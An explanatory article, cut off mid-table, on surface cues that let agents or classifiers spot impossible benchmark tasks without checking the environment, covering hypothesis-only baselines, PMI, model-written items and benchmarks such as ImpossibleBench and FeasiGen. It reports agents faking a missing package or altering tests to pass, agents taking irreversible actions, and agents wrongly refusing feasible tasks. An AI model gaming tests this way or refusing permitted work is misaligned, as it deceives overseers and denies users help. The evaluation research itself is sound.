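# Surface cues that reveal infeasible task variants without reasoning

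## What does it mean to recognise an infeasible task without reasoning?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out requests step by step using tools such as a calendar, a web browser or a command line. Some requests are impossible because the file does not exist, the program lacks the function, or the account lacks permission. To test whether agents notice, researchers take tasks that an agent can complete and change each one slightly to make it impossible. The test is meant to check whether the agent compares the request with the files, lists and tools available to it. But the change often leaves marks, such as an odd name or a clumsy phrase, and a model can score well simply by stopping whenever it meets one, without making that comparison.

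Impossible tasks are useful to evaluators because nobody can complete one honestly. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built four small code repositories that each needed a software package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, and told agents to get the repositories running. Passing tests, which would look like success on an ordinary repository, could then mean only that the agent had faked the package or altered the tests. One setup agent, SetupX, passed the tests in one of these ways in all 16 runs without a rule against faking and in 15 of the 24 runs with such a rule.

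Stopping early on an infeasible task also has practical benefits. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that carrying on until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early, depending on the model. Tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and users pay for them. Carrying on can also do permanent damage. In *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents cancelled a flight before discovering that they could not rebook it.

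The correct response is to stop and tell the user why, or to ask a question if the answer could make the request feasible. Liu and colleagues accept only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, and Matter counted a refusal as correct only if the agent reported that it could not configure the environment. Without such a requirement, an agent can get credit for doing nothing. τ-bench, a test with simulated airline and shop customers, grades an agent largely by the final state of a database, and in some of its tasks the correct final state is the unchanged one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returned immediately and did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks.

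*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which the agent must name the right obstacle, fabricate nothing and formally abandon the task for the right reason. In a baseline run on 64 impossible command-line tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 and met the whole standard in 26. An agent that fails to stop may therefore still have noticed the obstacle.

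### One meeting, two impossible rooms

Suppose an agent manages an office calendar, and its original task is "Move Tuesday's budget meeting to room 4B." The agent can open the building's room list with one tool call. The list contains 4B, and the room is free.

Variant A changes the sentence to "Move Tuesday's budget meeting to room Quorvex-9," but the building has no such room. Variant B keeps the original sentence and deletes 4B from the room list. Both are *infeasible variants*, which are feasible tasks made impossible by a small change. In both cases, the agent should report that the room is not on the list and perhaps ask which room the user meant. It would fail if it booked 4A instead without being asked to.

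Someone who sees only the sentences can pick out Variant A because hardly any real room is called Quorvex-9. The task is impossible because that name is missing from the list, not because it is strange. An office could give a room that name. The strangeness is a *surface cue*, a feature that predicts infeasibility in a given test set but does not cause it. Length and unusual wording can also be surface cues.

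The same person cannot recognise Variant B from the style of its request, because the request is identical, character for character, to the original. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a category for such tasks, whose goals look reasonable but do not fit the environment. Several test builders create variants like this on purpose. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives both members of a pair the same request and changes only the environment. Cheng and colleagues keep the request and remove the tools that every successful run had used. Liu and colleagues change exactly one thing per pair, which may be the request, the environment or the tools, so their collection can include both kinds of variant.

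Some surface cues come from the writer's habits and are called *annotation artifacts*. Whoever wrote Variant A, a person or a language model, had to make up a room, and made-up names tend to sound made up. To avoid this kind of problem, writers for SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading-comprehension dataset, were told to make unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones. Other cues come from the operation that turned the original into the variant, whoever performed it. Such a cue is called an *edit trace*, or perturbation fingerprint. Variant B can carry one in the room list rather than in the sentence. If the list still has the heading "24 rooms" above 23 entries, the mismatch shows that the list was altered.

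Two tools for finding cues follow from the example. A *surface-only baseline* is a classifier or agent that isn't shown the information that establishes infeasibility, here the room list. Its score measures how well surface cues alone predict infeasibility. It could be nearly perfect on an even mix of originals and Variant As, but it would get only half right on an even mix of originals and Variant Bs. A *control edit* is the same kind and size as the harmful edit but leaves the task feasible. For Variant B, deleting room 7C creates the same mismatch between the heading and the list, but the meeting can still move to 4B. For Variant A, the control is a request that names a real room with an equally strange name.

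### Three grounds for stopping

Suppose the agent declines to move the meeting. It may have opened the room list and found no such room. It may have used prior knowledge, such as that this calendar program cannot change the room once guests have accepted. Or it may have reacted to surface cues in the request. Only the last is *leakage*, which means reaching the right answer without using whatever makes the task impossible.

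"Reasoning" overstates the complexity of the check, which a ten-line script can perform by searching the list for "4B". Two changes show which information an agent's decision depends on. If 4B is put back on the list and the sentence stays the same, an agent that checked the list now goes ahead. If a real room is given the name Quorvex-9, an agent that reacted to the name still stops.

Sometimes an agent can tell from the request alone that a task is infeasible. If the user writes "move the meeting to room 4B and leave it in 2A", the request contradicts itself, and an agent that refuses after reading it has found the actual obstacle. In 166 of the 263 pairs that Liu and colleagues built, the trigger is visible in the request or the tool list before the agent does anything. This is not a defect in itself, because a missing detail or tool can be what makes the task impossible.

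Timing helps somewhat to tell the grounds apart. Chen and colleagues define a decision point as the first moment at which decisive evidence about feasibility is available, possibly after a tool call. In Variant B, this is when the agent opens the room list. An agent that stops earlier has no evidence from the environment, so it is relying on memory or a cue, or it simply stops often. Stopping later is weaker evidence that the agent used the list, since it can open the list and still refuse because of the name.

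A high score from a surface-only baseline does not prove leakage when background knowledge is enough to show that a task is infeasible. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, describes a request for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the videos by upload date and kept scrolling without ever recognising the problem. Anyone who knows that YouTube dates from 2005 can reject the request without opening the site. An agent that rejected it on that basis would be right for a good reason, but a surface-only baseline built on a large language model has the same information and would also be right.

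A correct refusal does not prove knowledge either. The phrase "46 years ago" is unusual in a request about online video, and a model might refuse because of the phrase alone. Such a model would also refuse a request for a video of a concert that took place 46 years ago, even though that request is feasible.

Knowledge can also be out of date. If the office has installed a newer calendar program that allows room changes, an agent that refuses from memory is wrong, and it looks just like an agent misled by a cue, because neither checked the program. Some of what a model learned in training may also concern the test rather than the world, such as that tasks about a certain program in a certain benchmark tend to be impossible, which is hard to call knowledge of the program.

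Memory can also have the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues found that models correctly answered tasks whose necessary tools were missing. They inspected 100 such cases by hand, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public datasets behind the test. It is probably sensible for testers to mark items that can be answered from a known fact and count them separately, since neither "reasoning" nor "leakage" describes them well.

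### The two error rates

An agent can fail in two directions. The *false continue rate*, a measure that Cheng and colleagues define, is the share of infeasible tasks that an agent treats as feasible. The *false stop rate* is the share of feasible tasks that an agent declares infeasible. As conditional probabilities:

- false continue rate = P(agent treats the task as feasible | the task is infeasible)
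- false stop rate = P(agent declares the task infeasible | the task is feasible)

The table gives both rates for four imaginary agents on the meeting-room tasks. The last column is for the control edit for Variant A, a real room with a strange name.

| Agent | False continues, Variant A | False continues, Variant B | False stops, original | False stops, real room with odd name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
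| Always continues | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always stops | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops at odd names | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Looks the room up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Judged by false continues alone, the agent that always stops does as well as the agent that looks the room up. Including the originals separates the two, because the agent that always stops makes false stops on them. But the agent that stops at odd names has zero errors of either kind in a test made of originals and Variant As. The false stop rate is therefore necessary for detecting agents that always stop, but it can reveal reliance on a surface cue only if some feasible tasks also carry that cue. The *base rate*, the share of infeasible items in a test set or in a recognisable part of it, makes overall accuracy even harder to interpret, because an agent that always stops scores well where most items are infeasible.

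Suppose an agent sees only the sentence and stops with probability *p*. The original and Variant B have the same sentence, so it stops on each with probability *p*. Its false stop rate is *p* and its false continue rate is 1 − *p*, which always sum to 1. Making this agent more cautious therefore replaces false continues with false stops without reducing the total error. If the two runs are independent, it handles both members of a pair correctly with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%. Liu and colleagues state the same ceiling for an agent that acts at random without regard to content, and zero for an agent that always acts or always refuses. They therefore score by pairs, and the best of the 17 models they tested got 59.5% of the pairs right.

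Real results show the same trade-off. Luo and colleagues added an instruction about abstaining to an agent's prompt and ran it on 60 pairs. Correct stops rose from 61.7% to 68.3% (four more tasks), while completed feasible tasks fell from 68.3% to 63.3% (three fewer). The share of pairs with both halves right fell from 48.3% to 46.7%, although the instruction would have looked like an improvement if only the infeasible tasks had been scored.

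The same gap makes one result hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues measured average false continue rates from 23.5% to 73.9% among single agents. When they split the work between a model that plans and a model that executes, the best combination had a rate of 2.6%. However, they ran these combinations only on infeasible tasks, and to calculate a joint score they used the success rate that the executing model had achieved alone on feasible ones. The 2.6% could therefore reflect a planner that was much better at spotting missing tools, or one that was just quicker to reject requests.

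The completion rate on feasible tasks is a poor substitute for the missing rate, because agents also fail at tasks they are right to attempt. Chen and colleagues count completion and wrong abstention separately. They searched for better harnesses (the prompts and control code around a model), and one search rewarded only correct abstention. On 45 feasible command-line tasks not used in the search, the resulting agent solved 55.6% and wrongly abstained on 4.4%, so it had attempted most of the tasks it did not solve.

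## What traces do human and AI writers leave in infeasible items?

An agent that stops at odd names can score well only if odd names are more common in infeasible tasks than in feasible ones. Writers can create this kind of imbalance without intending to. A writer who needs a hundred requests for missing files will look for a quick way to produce them, and may keep asking for "the archived copy" of something because old copies do go missing. Each request is impossible and reads naturally, but if the writer seldom uses "archived" in feasible requests, the word becomes an annotation artifact.

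Much of the evidence on such habits comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). To build the SNLI dataset, Bowman and colleagues showed photo captions to crowdworkers. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (a contradiction). Writing infeasible tasks is similar because the writer knows the label in advance, and the label is supposed to depend on comparing the text with the caption or, for infeasible tasks, the agent's environment.

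### Guessing the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise and used only the hypothesis's words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

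Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. The idea came partly from an earlier test in which a model chooses the right ending for a short story. Schwartz and colleagues had achieved the best result on that test with a classifier that used the style of the endings but not the story.

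The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. On three of the five datasets in which people had only judged ready-made pairs, the network did no better than always guessing the most common label. This fits the idea that the cues come from writers, but Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. On one dataset that a program had converted from another task, the network scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for guessing the most common label. Many hypotheses in that dataset were sentences such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Part of the score therefore probably reflects background knowledge, as with the request for a 46-year-old YouTube video.

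In SNLI, the words that give away a label reflect how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" and "sleeping". The captions mostly describe people doing things, and the easiest way to contradict almost any activity is to say that the person is sleeping. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they added details the caption left open, using words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", or gave a purpose for the action.

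These strategies also affected hypothesis length. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailments used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

Some of the habits may have come from the task's designers. The instructions for SNLI used the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence. "Animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick" all match patterns that later revealed the labels.

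### Pointwise mutual information

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between each word and each label. It compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(word, class) = log₂ [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

Suppose a test set has 1,000 requests, of which 500 are infeasible. The word "archived" appears in 40 requests, and 36 of those are infeasible. Then:

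- p(archived, infeasible) = 36/1,000 = 0.036
- p(archived) = 40/1,000 = 0.04
- p(infeasible) = 500/1,000 = 0.5
- PMI = log₂ [0.036 / (0.04 × 0.5)] = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85

A PMI of zero would mean the word gives no information about the class. Here, "archived" appears in infeasible requests 1.8 times as often as it would by chance. For the feasible class, the same calculation gives log₂ 0.2, or about −2.3, because the word appears there only a fifth as often as it would by chance.

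Rare words distort the ranking. If "marzipan" appears only once, in an infeasible request, its PMI is log₂ 2 = 1, higher than the score for "archived", even though one occurrence is very little evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts, a step called smoothing. If the classes stay balanced, adding 100 to each word's count in each class gives "archived" counts of 136 and 104 and a PMI of about 0.18, while "marzipan" has counts of 101 and 100 and a PMI of about 0.01. Adding 100 suits a dataset with hundreds of thousands of sentences, but a small test set would need less.

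A word with a high PMI can still be a weak cue on its own. A guesser that answered "infeasible" whenever it saw "archived", and tossed a coin otherwise, would be right 51.6% of the time on this test set. Likewise, in SNLI, none of the five top-ranked contradiction words appeared in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier reached 67% by combining many weak cues, most of which a person reading the items would probably miss.

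### Do language models write more cleanly?

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether language models, which don't get bored or hurry to finish a batch, write more varied items than crowdworkers. They gave three models nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, then trained two classifiers on the hypotheses alone. One classifier used only single words, and the other was based on BERT, a small language model. The table shows how often each classifier predicted the correct label.

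| Writer of the hypotheses | Single words only | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's sentences revealed the most about their labels, although those labels were the most accurate. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each writer by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowdworkers'. Test builders usually review model-written items by checking whether each one is correct, and that check would not have detected this problem.

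GPT-4 often repeated itself. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of the roughly 44,500 contradictions it wrote for the training set. Swimming, like sleeping, rules out most of what people do in photographs, so GPT-4 was using the crowdworkers' strategy with less variety. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that ten words were enough to label over 60% of any model's hypotheses correctly, but on SNLI, ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label. One likely reason is that people in a crowd have different habits, while a single model run with a single prompt has only one set.

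The models also shared some writing habits with people. BERT trained on the crowdworkers' sentences labelled 88% of GPT-4's sentences correctly, compared with 72% of the crowdworkers' own. GPT-4's sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same captions, so it had not simply copied SNLI. Some cues that a model learned from older human-written datasets could therefore help it on a new test written by another model.

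Instructions influenced the models much as they may have influenced the crowdworkers. The words "someone" and "catch", which gave away Llama's neutral sentences, both appeared in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence. If a builder shows a model one impossible task and asks for 200 more, the new tasks will probably repeat the example's wording.

These results come from raw output of models released in 2023, so they may overstate the problem for newer models or filtered datasets. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found strong cues in more recent material. It used six features that ignore meaning, including length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging, and reported the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen item of one class above a randomly chosen item of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.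 On MedHallu, a 2025 test that pairs a reference conclusion from medical research with a false answer written by a model, the six features gave an AUC of 0.821, and length alone gave 0.710. On HaluEval QA, where false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, the AUC was 0.973.

MedHallu's result could mean that the model has particular habits when it writes something false, or only that the classifier is distinguishing the model's prose from the researchers'. A benchmark in which people wrote the feasible tasks and a model wrote the infeasible ones would have the same weakness. Having one model write both would remove the difference in authorship but not the habits tied to the label, which appeared in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment even though each model had written all three kinds of sentence.

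Evidence about unanswerable questions is thinner. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a classifier on the words of questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.87. The same method scored only 0.59 on CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit users, some of which rest on a false assumption. These users weren't trying to write unanswerable questions, so they had no reason to adopt a special style. This suggests that SelfAware's cues come mainly from how it was built. However, its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects, so the 0.87 can't be attributed to writers' habits alone.

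Some builders try to make model-written questions more varied. *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a set of patients' questions that contain false beliefs about cancer, used both fixed and randomly chosen examples in its prompt. That should make the model less likely to copy a single example, but the false-belief questions may still differ from ordinary ones. There seem to be no comparable measurements on impossible agent tasks written by a model. GPT-4's 96% is a good reason to make them, but it doesn't predict their results.

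### Invented names

A crowdworker can contradict a caption with ordinary words, but someone writing a request for a missing room, file or function has to name it, which can lead to made-up names like Quorvex-9. For *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (2023), GPT-4 invented sports called "hydrosprint" and "aeropaddleball" and jobs called "sonotextilist" and "quantumbotanialist". Most of its names join a scientific-sounding prefix to another word, and someone who has seen a few could probably recognise another. These examples don't show how often models write such names into impossible tasks.

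Sometimes the builder asks for text that looks invented. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the real names in documents with fictional ones to study how memory affects reasoning. Its prompt bans ordinary first names, surnames and city names, and asks for plausible names "still looking clearly invented". The fictional names there don't mark a task as impossible, but the same instruction in a set of infeasible tasks would put a surface cue into every one.

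An ordinary name can also become a cue if a model uses it too often. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 short stories from four models. The name "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of them and was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. It was far rarer in the one set of training data they could examine, so a test builder can't predict which names a model will overuse from how common they are in its training data. If a model wrote "email the report to Elias" for a missing contact, and the feasible tasks took their names from a real address book, "Elias" would predict infeasibility without looking strange. This extrapolates from fiction, and a prompt for office tasks may produce different names.

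Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories by 20 models. When they gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A builder who tells a model to avoid common names may therefore get names that are both repetitive and odd.

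Nonexistent names can look ordinary. *HalluLens* (2025) asks language models to invent some of its names and creates others by mixing existing ones, as in the species "Penapis lusitanica". *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombines parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and discards any that appear in a very large collection of text. Two raters found them about as plausible as rare real ones, although the made-up names of events, works and places seemed less specific. A classifier might still detect differences the raters missed. Recombination can also make the surrounding sentence awkward, a problem *MultiHoax* (2025) mentions when discussing name swaps in existing questions.

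Even a plausible made-up name is unfamiliar, and this seems to affect how models respond. Jung and Gonen found that, across eight models, the rate of declining to answer about nonexistent things correlated strongly with the rate for rare real things (0.755) and much less with the rate for common ones (0.322). Wagner asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, factual questions about invented countries and prominent real ones. The model's confidence in its answers separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, but was no better than chance on the Reddit questions. Wagner attributes the separation to the model recognising the invented countries as fictional. But since the real countries were all prominent, the model may just have been less confident about names that were rare or absent in its training data. Questions about obscure real places would help decide between these explanations.

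A model trained on much of the web has probably seen the name of every real country, so an unfamiliar country name is a sensible reason to hesitate. But most names of folders on people's computers or rooms in their offices appear nowhere in the training data. An agent that assumes these don't exist because their names are unfamiliar will refuse many requests it could have carried out.

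## What traces does editing a feasible agent task leave?

Infeasible variants can still stand out when the test builder has none of the habits described so far, such as favouring certain words or inventing names. This is because an edit that makes a task impossible also changes other things about it. For example, deleting a sentence shortens the request, and removing a tool shortens the tool list.

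The side effects of an edit are obvious when the original and the variant are next to each other, but an agent usually sees only one of them. A short request is useful evidence of infeasibility only if short requests tend to be infeasible across the whole test set. How much an edit trace reveals therefore depends on how much the feasible tasks vary in the same respect, such as length.

### Deleting a needed fact

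Mathematics word problems show the effect of a deletion most simply, because everything the solver needs is in the text:

"A rose costs 3 euros. A tulip costs 1 euro less than a rose. A lily costs twice as much as a tulip. How much do four lilies cost?"

A tulip costs 2 euros and a lily 4, so the answer is 16. Without the second sentence, the price of a tulip is unknown and nobody can answer the question. The edited problem is one sentence shorter, mentions a tulip without giving its price, and includes a price for roses that is no longer needed.

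How far can a guesser get on length alone? Suppose half the problems are originals, spread evenly over *k* consecutive lengths, and the other half are variants, each one sentence shorter than its original. The two groups then overlap except at the ends, and the best guesser that sees only length is right with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/(2*k*)

If a template gives every original four sentences, *k* is 1 and the guesser is always right. If originals have four to eight sentences, *k* is 5 and the guesser is right 60% of the time, because it always classifies problems of three or eight sentences correctly and guesses at random on the rest.

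How easily a script can detect the deletion also depends on the position of the deleted sentence. If the builder deletes the sentence about lilies, the question mentions a flower that appears nowhere else, and a script will detect this by comparing the question's words with the rest of the text. Deleting the sentence about tulips leaves a subtler gap, but a script could still flag any flower that appears only once in the text.

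Such a script fails if answerable problems also contain quantities that can't be worked out. If the original also said "An orchid costs twice as much as a peony", nobody could work out the price of an orchid, but the price of lilies would still be 4 euros. To tell this problem from the variant, a solver has to start at the lilies and trace the prices backwards, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

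In an agent task, unlike a word problem, a fact missing from the request may be available elsewhere. Deleting the email address from "Send the contract to Dana's new address, dana@example.com" leaves "Send the contract to Dana's new address." This looks incomplete, but people often write such requests and expect the assistant to look in the contacts. The omission is only a surface cue until the agent has looked, because the task is feasible if the address is there.

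A builder can also leave the request alone and delete Dana's record from the contacts, which puts the trace in the data. Customer numbers may jump from 317 to 319, or old invoices may still refer to customer 318. Real databases have such gaps because people delete records for ordinary reasons, but a program-generated test database may have only one, where the builder removed the record the task needs.

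### Substituting a name

Swapping one name for another usually keeps the length about the same, so the earlier formula is little help to a guesser. But the rest of the request may still fit the old name. A program that replaces only the word "invoice" with "receipt" turns "an invoice" into "an receipt". If the request mentions a room twice and the edit changes only one mention, the two no longer agree. A language model doing the edit would probably fix both errors, leaving the new name as the main cue.

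In *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), the wrong name is often the name of a form field. The benchmark runs on ServiceNow, software that companies use for things like IT requests and equipment orders. It has 341 workflows, each at two levels of difficulty. At the easier level, the agent gets the steps in a chat message. At the harder level, it gets a ticket and may have to look up the instructions. At each level, 52 workflows are infeasible. Some require the agent to fill in a field that does not exist, and others require it to order an item in an invalid configuration.

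Odd words alone would not reveal the infeasible tasks, because the feasible ones are full of them too. In one feasible task, the agent must enter "gigantean stageworthy plowable" and two more rare words in the "Justification" field. A detector of rare words would wrongly flag this task as infeasible. To avoid that, it would have to distinguish field names from the text entered in them.

Zhang and colleagues quote agent traces in which the missing fields are named "Situation since" and "Life community". All four words are common, so a rare-word detector would miss them, but neither pair sounds like a real form label. In the "Situation since" trace, the agent uses an action called "report infeasible", which Boisvert and colleagues introduced for WorkArena++, so it is plausible, though not certain, that the names come from their tasks.

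Even a natural-sounding field name could be a cue. Real forms have a fixed set of labels, such as "Short description", "Impact" and "Category", and feasible requests repeat them. A classifier trained on enough of these requests could learn the labels and flag any other. It would have more trouble if the builder borrowed a label from a different form. For example, "Serial number" is a field on the hardware form, so a request to fill it in on a form that lacks that field would still contain only familiar labels. To catch that, the classifier would have to learn a fact about the software, namely which labels belong to which form.

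The invalid orders may be harder to spot from their wording. If the catalogue offered a tablet only in purple, a request for a green one would be impossible but would contain no unusual words.

For some of the infeasible tasks, Boisvert and colleagues also require the agent to give a reason by naming the missing field. A bare refusal is then not enough, but the agent could still rely on a cue. If it found "Life community" odd, it could name that field without ever opening the form.

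A form field that is missing from the visible page may still exist in an unopened tab. In one run, an agent filled in every field of a change request except "Close notes", which was in a tab it had not opened, and then overwrote another field with the text meant for "Close notes". In one of the traces from Zhang and colleagues, the agent did not see "Situation since" on the page and reported the task infeasible. In another, the agent kept scrolling to look for "Life community". Their scoring gives 2 points for reporting and 1 for searching further. On a form with unopened tabs, searching further is the more careful choice, and an agent that stops after one look may have reported the task infeasible because the label looked strange.

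None of the five agents that Boisvert and colleagues tested solved any infeasible tasks, while people solved all of those they attempted at the easier level and 87.5% at the harder one. We can learn little about cues from this, because the agents, built on models from 2024 and earlier, completed at most 3.8% of tasks of any kind at either level.

### Adding a contradiction

A builder can make a request impossible by adding a condition that conflicts with the rest, as in "Delete the drafts folder and keep every file in it where it is." The condition makes the request longer and often adds a word such as "without", "only" or "keep". If the original requests have no conditions, a classifier that counts conditions will separate them from the variants. It will fail if the feasible requests also have conditions, such as "Delete the drafts folder, but move every file in it to the archive first."

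Changing an existing condition leaves fewer traces than adding a new one. For example, "Book room 4B from 3 pm to 4 pm for one hour" becomes impossible if "one hour" becomes "two hours", but the number of words stays the same and every word is ordinary.

The sentence still contains the obstacle, so a surface-only baseline built on a language model could find it by reasoning. A classifier that counts words and ignores their order is a better choice because it cannot work out that one hour is shorter than two hours.

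### Changing a test

In programming tasks, the contradiction can lie between the request and the tests that check the result. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes coding problems from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and alters their tests so that no program can satisfy both the tests and the written specification. One edit, "one-off", changes the expected result in one test. The other, "conflicting", duplicates tests and gives the copies different expected results.

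Suppose the specification asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and one test expects 3 for "banana". The one-off edit changes the 3 to a 4. The test file keeps its length, and nothing in that line looks wrong to someone who has not read the specification. However, if the other tests expect 2 for "apple" and 0 for "rhythm", a reader can guess that the function counts vowels and see that 4 is wrong for "banana". A reader may miss the altered value if there are fewer tests or the function's purpose is harder to guess.

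The conflicting edit keeps the test that expects 3 and adds one that expects 4 for the same word. A short script could find this conflict without knowing what a vowel is, by looking for the same input with two expected results. The conflict is also a real obstacle, because a function that always returns the same result for the same word must fail one of the tests. Such a pair is a surface cue rather than proof of infeasibility only where a function can correctly return different results for the same input. For example, a function that hands out ticket numbers should return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second, and an agent that treats every such pair as an error will refuse a feasible task.

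*ImpossibleBench* used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to make the edits. If the model tends to alter the first test in a file, or to raise a number by one, that pattern will recur throughout the collection. A code repository can also reveal an edit directly, since an agent with command-line access can run a single command to list any test file that the builder changed but did not commit.

A detector can avoid relying on how a test looks by working out the correct behaviour before seeing any tests. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this with tasks altered in the style of ImpossibleBench. An agent explores the code with the tests hidden, and a conflict counts as detected only if there is a machine-checked proof or a result from running a generated specification. An odd-looking test cannot influence a specification derived without it, although the specification may be wrong for other reasons. The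 evaluation also includes the unedited tasks so that false alarms can be measured.

### Removing a tool

Removing a tool leaves the request unchanged, but the agent may still be able to complete the task with another tool. For example, an agent without a dictionary may get a definition from a search engine. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier edits, which replaced tools with similar ones or cut information from the instructions, could make a task harder without making it impossible. Their method, FeasiGen, chooses which tools to remove by looking at how successful agents worked.

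They start with tasks that have a fixed list of tools, T, so that an agent cannot find a replacement elsewhere. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt each task, and every success yields a set of tools that the model used. The *critical tools*, C, are those that appear in all of the sets:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

The infeasible variant gets the list that remains when the critical tools are gone:

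T′ = T \ C

If a task is to refund an order and email the customer, one model might find the order by its number, another might find it by the customer's name, and a third might also read the refund policy, but all three call "refund" and "send email". Those two tools are critical, so the infeasible variant removes them and keeps the rest.

The method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 originals in four benchmarks. Two people experienced with such agents then checked whether any remaining tool could do the job in a sample of 283, and confirmed 268 (94.7%) as infeasible. In 8 of the other 15, an equivalent tool was still on the list, such as a search engine when the dictionary had been removed. In 2, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. The checkers gave no clear reason for the last 5.

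#### Is the shorter list a cue?

The variant's tool list is always shorter than the original's, and the formula for sentence length applies here too. If the original lists are spread evenly over *k* consecutive sizes and each variant loses *d* tools, with *d* no larger than *k*, a guesser given only the number of tools is right with probability 1/2 + *d*/(2*k*). Removing two tools instead of one therefore doubles the guesser's advantage over chance. In the sample that Cheng and colleagues checked, 96 of the 283 tasks had lost more than one tool.

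The cue is strongest if every original task has the same tool list, because then any task with a shorter list must be a variant. τ-bench, one of the four benchmarks, comes close to this, since its airline tasks share one set of tools and its shop tasks another. An agent would need to know the full set, perhaps from seeing the benchmark in training, to notice that a tool was missing. If models used this cue, they should do well on τ-bench. But eight of the nine models that Cheng and colleagues compared continued more often on its infeasible tasks than on those of any other benchmark, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, continued on 99.1%. This counts against the idea that these models were simply reacting to a short list. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the long chains of tool calls and the back-and-forth with a customer make missing tools harder to notice.

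A gap in a family of tools could be a cue even for an agent that has never seen the full list. If a calendar has "create event", "update event" and "list events", a missing "delete event" is easy to notice. A description that refers to "the ID returned by find user" also stands out when no such tool exists. The missing delete tool blocks the request "Cancel Tuesday's meeting" but doesn't matter for "What meetings do I have on Tuesday?" An agent that stops at the second request is reacting to the gap without considering whether the request needs the missing tool. Many real tool sets also lack a delete function on purpose, so a gap does not prove that anyone removed something.

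The unedited requests can also carry a trace. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if all three models completed it with the same critical tools. These are probably easier tasks with one obvious route, and 1,291 of the originals have no infeasible variant. A classifier that saw only the requests and learned perfectly which tasks have variants could not tell a variant from its own original, but across the whole collection it would rank infeasible tasks above feasible ones with an AUC of about 0.78. Comparing variants only with their own originals would remove this effect.

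Cheng and colleagues report no baseline that uses only surface features of the requests or the tool lists, so the strength of these cues is unknown.

#### How the models did

Cheng and colleagues told each model to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient, and to answer "STOP" with a reason if a required tool was missing. The table gives their results, averaged over the four benchmarks.

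| Model | Originals completed | False continues on variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
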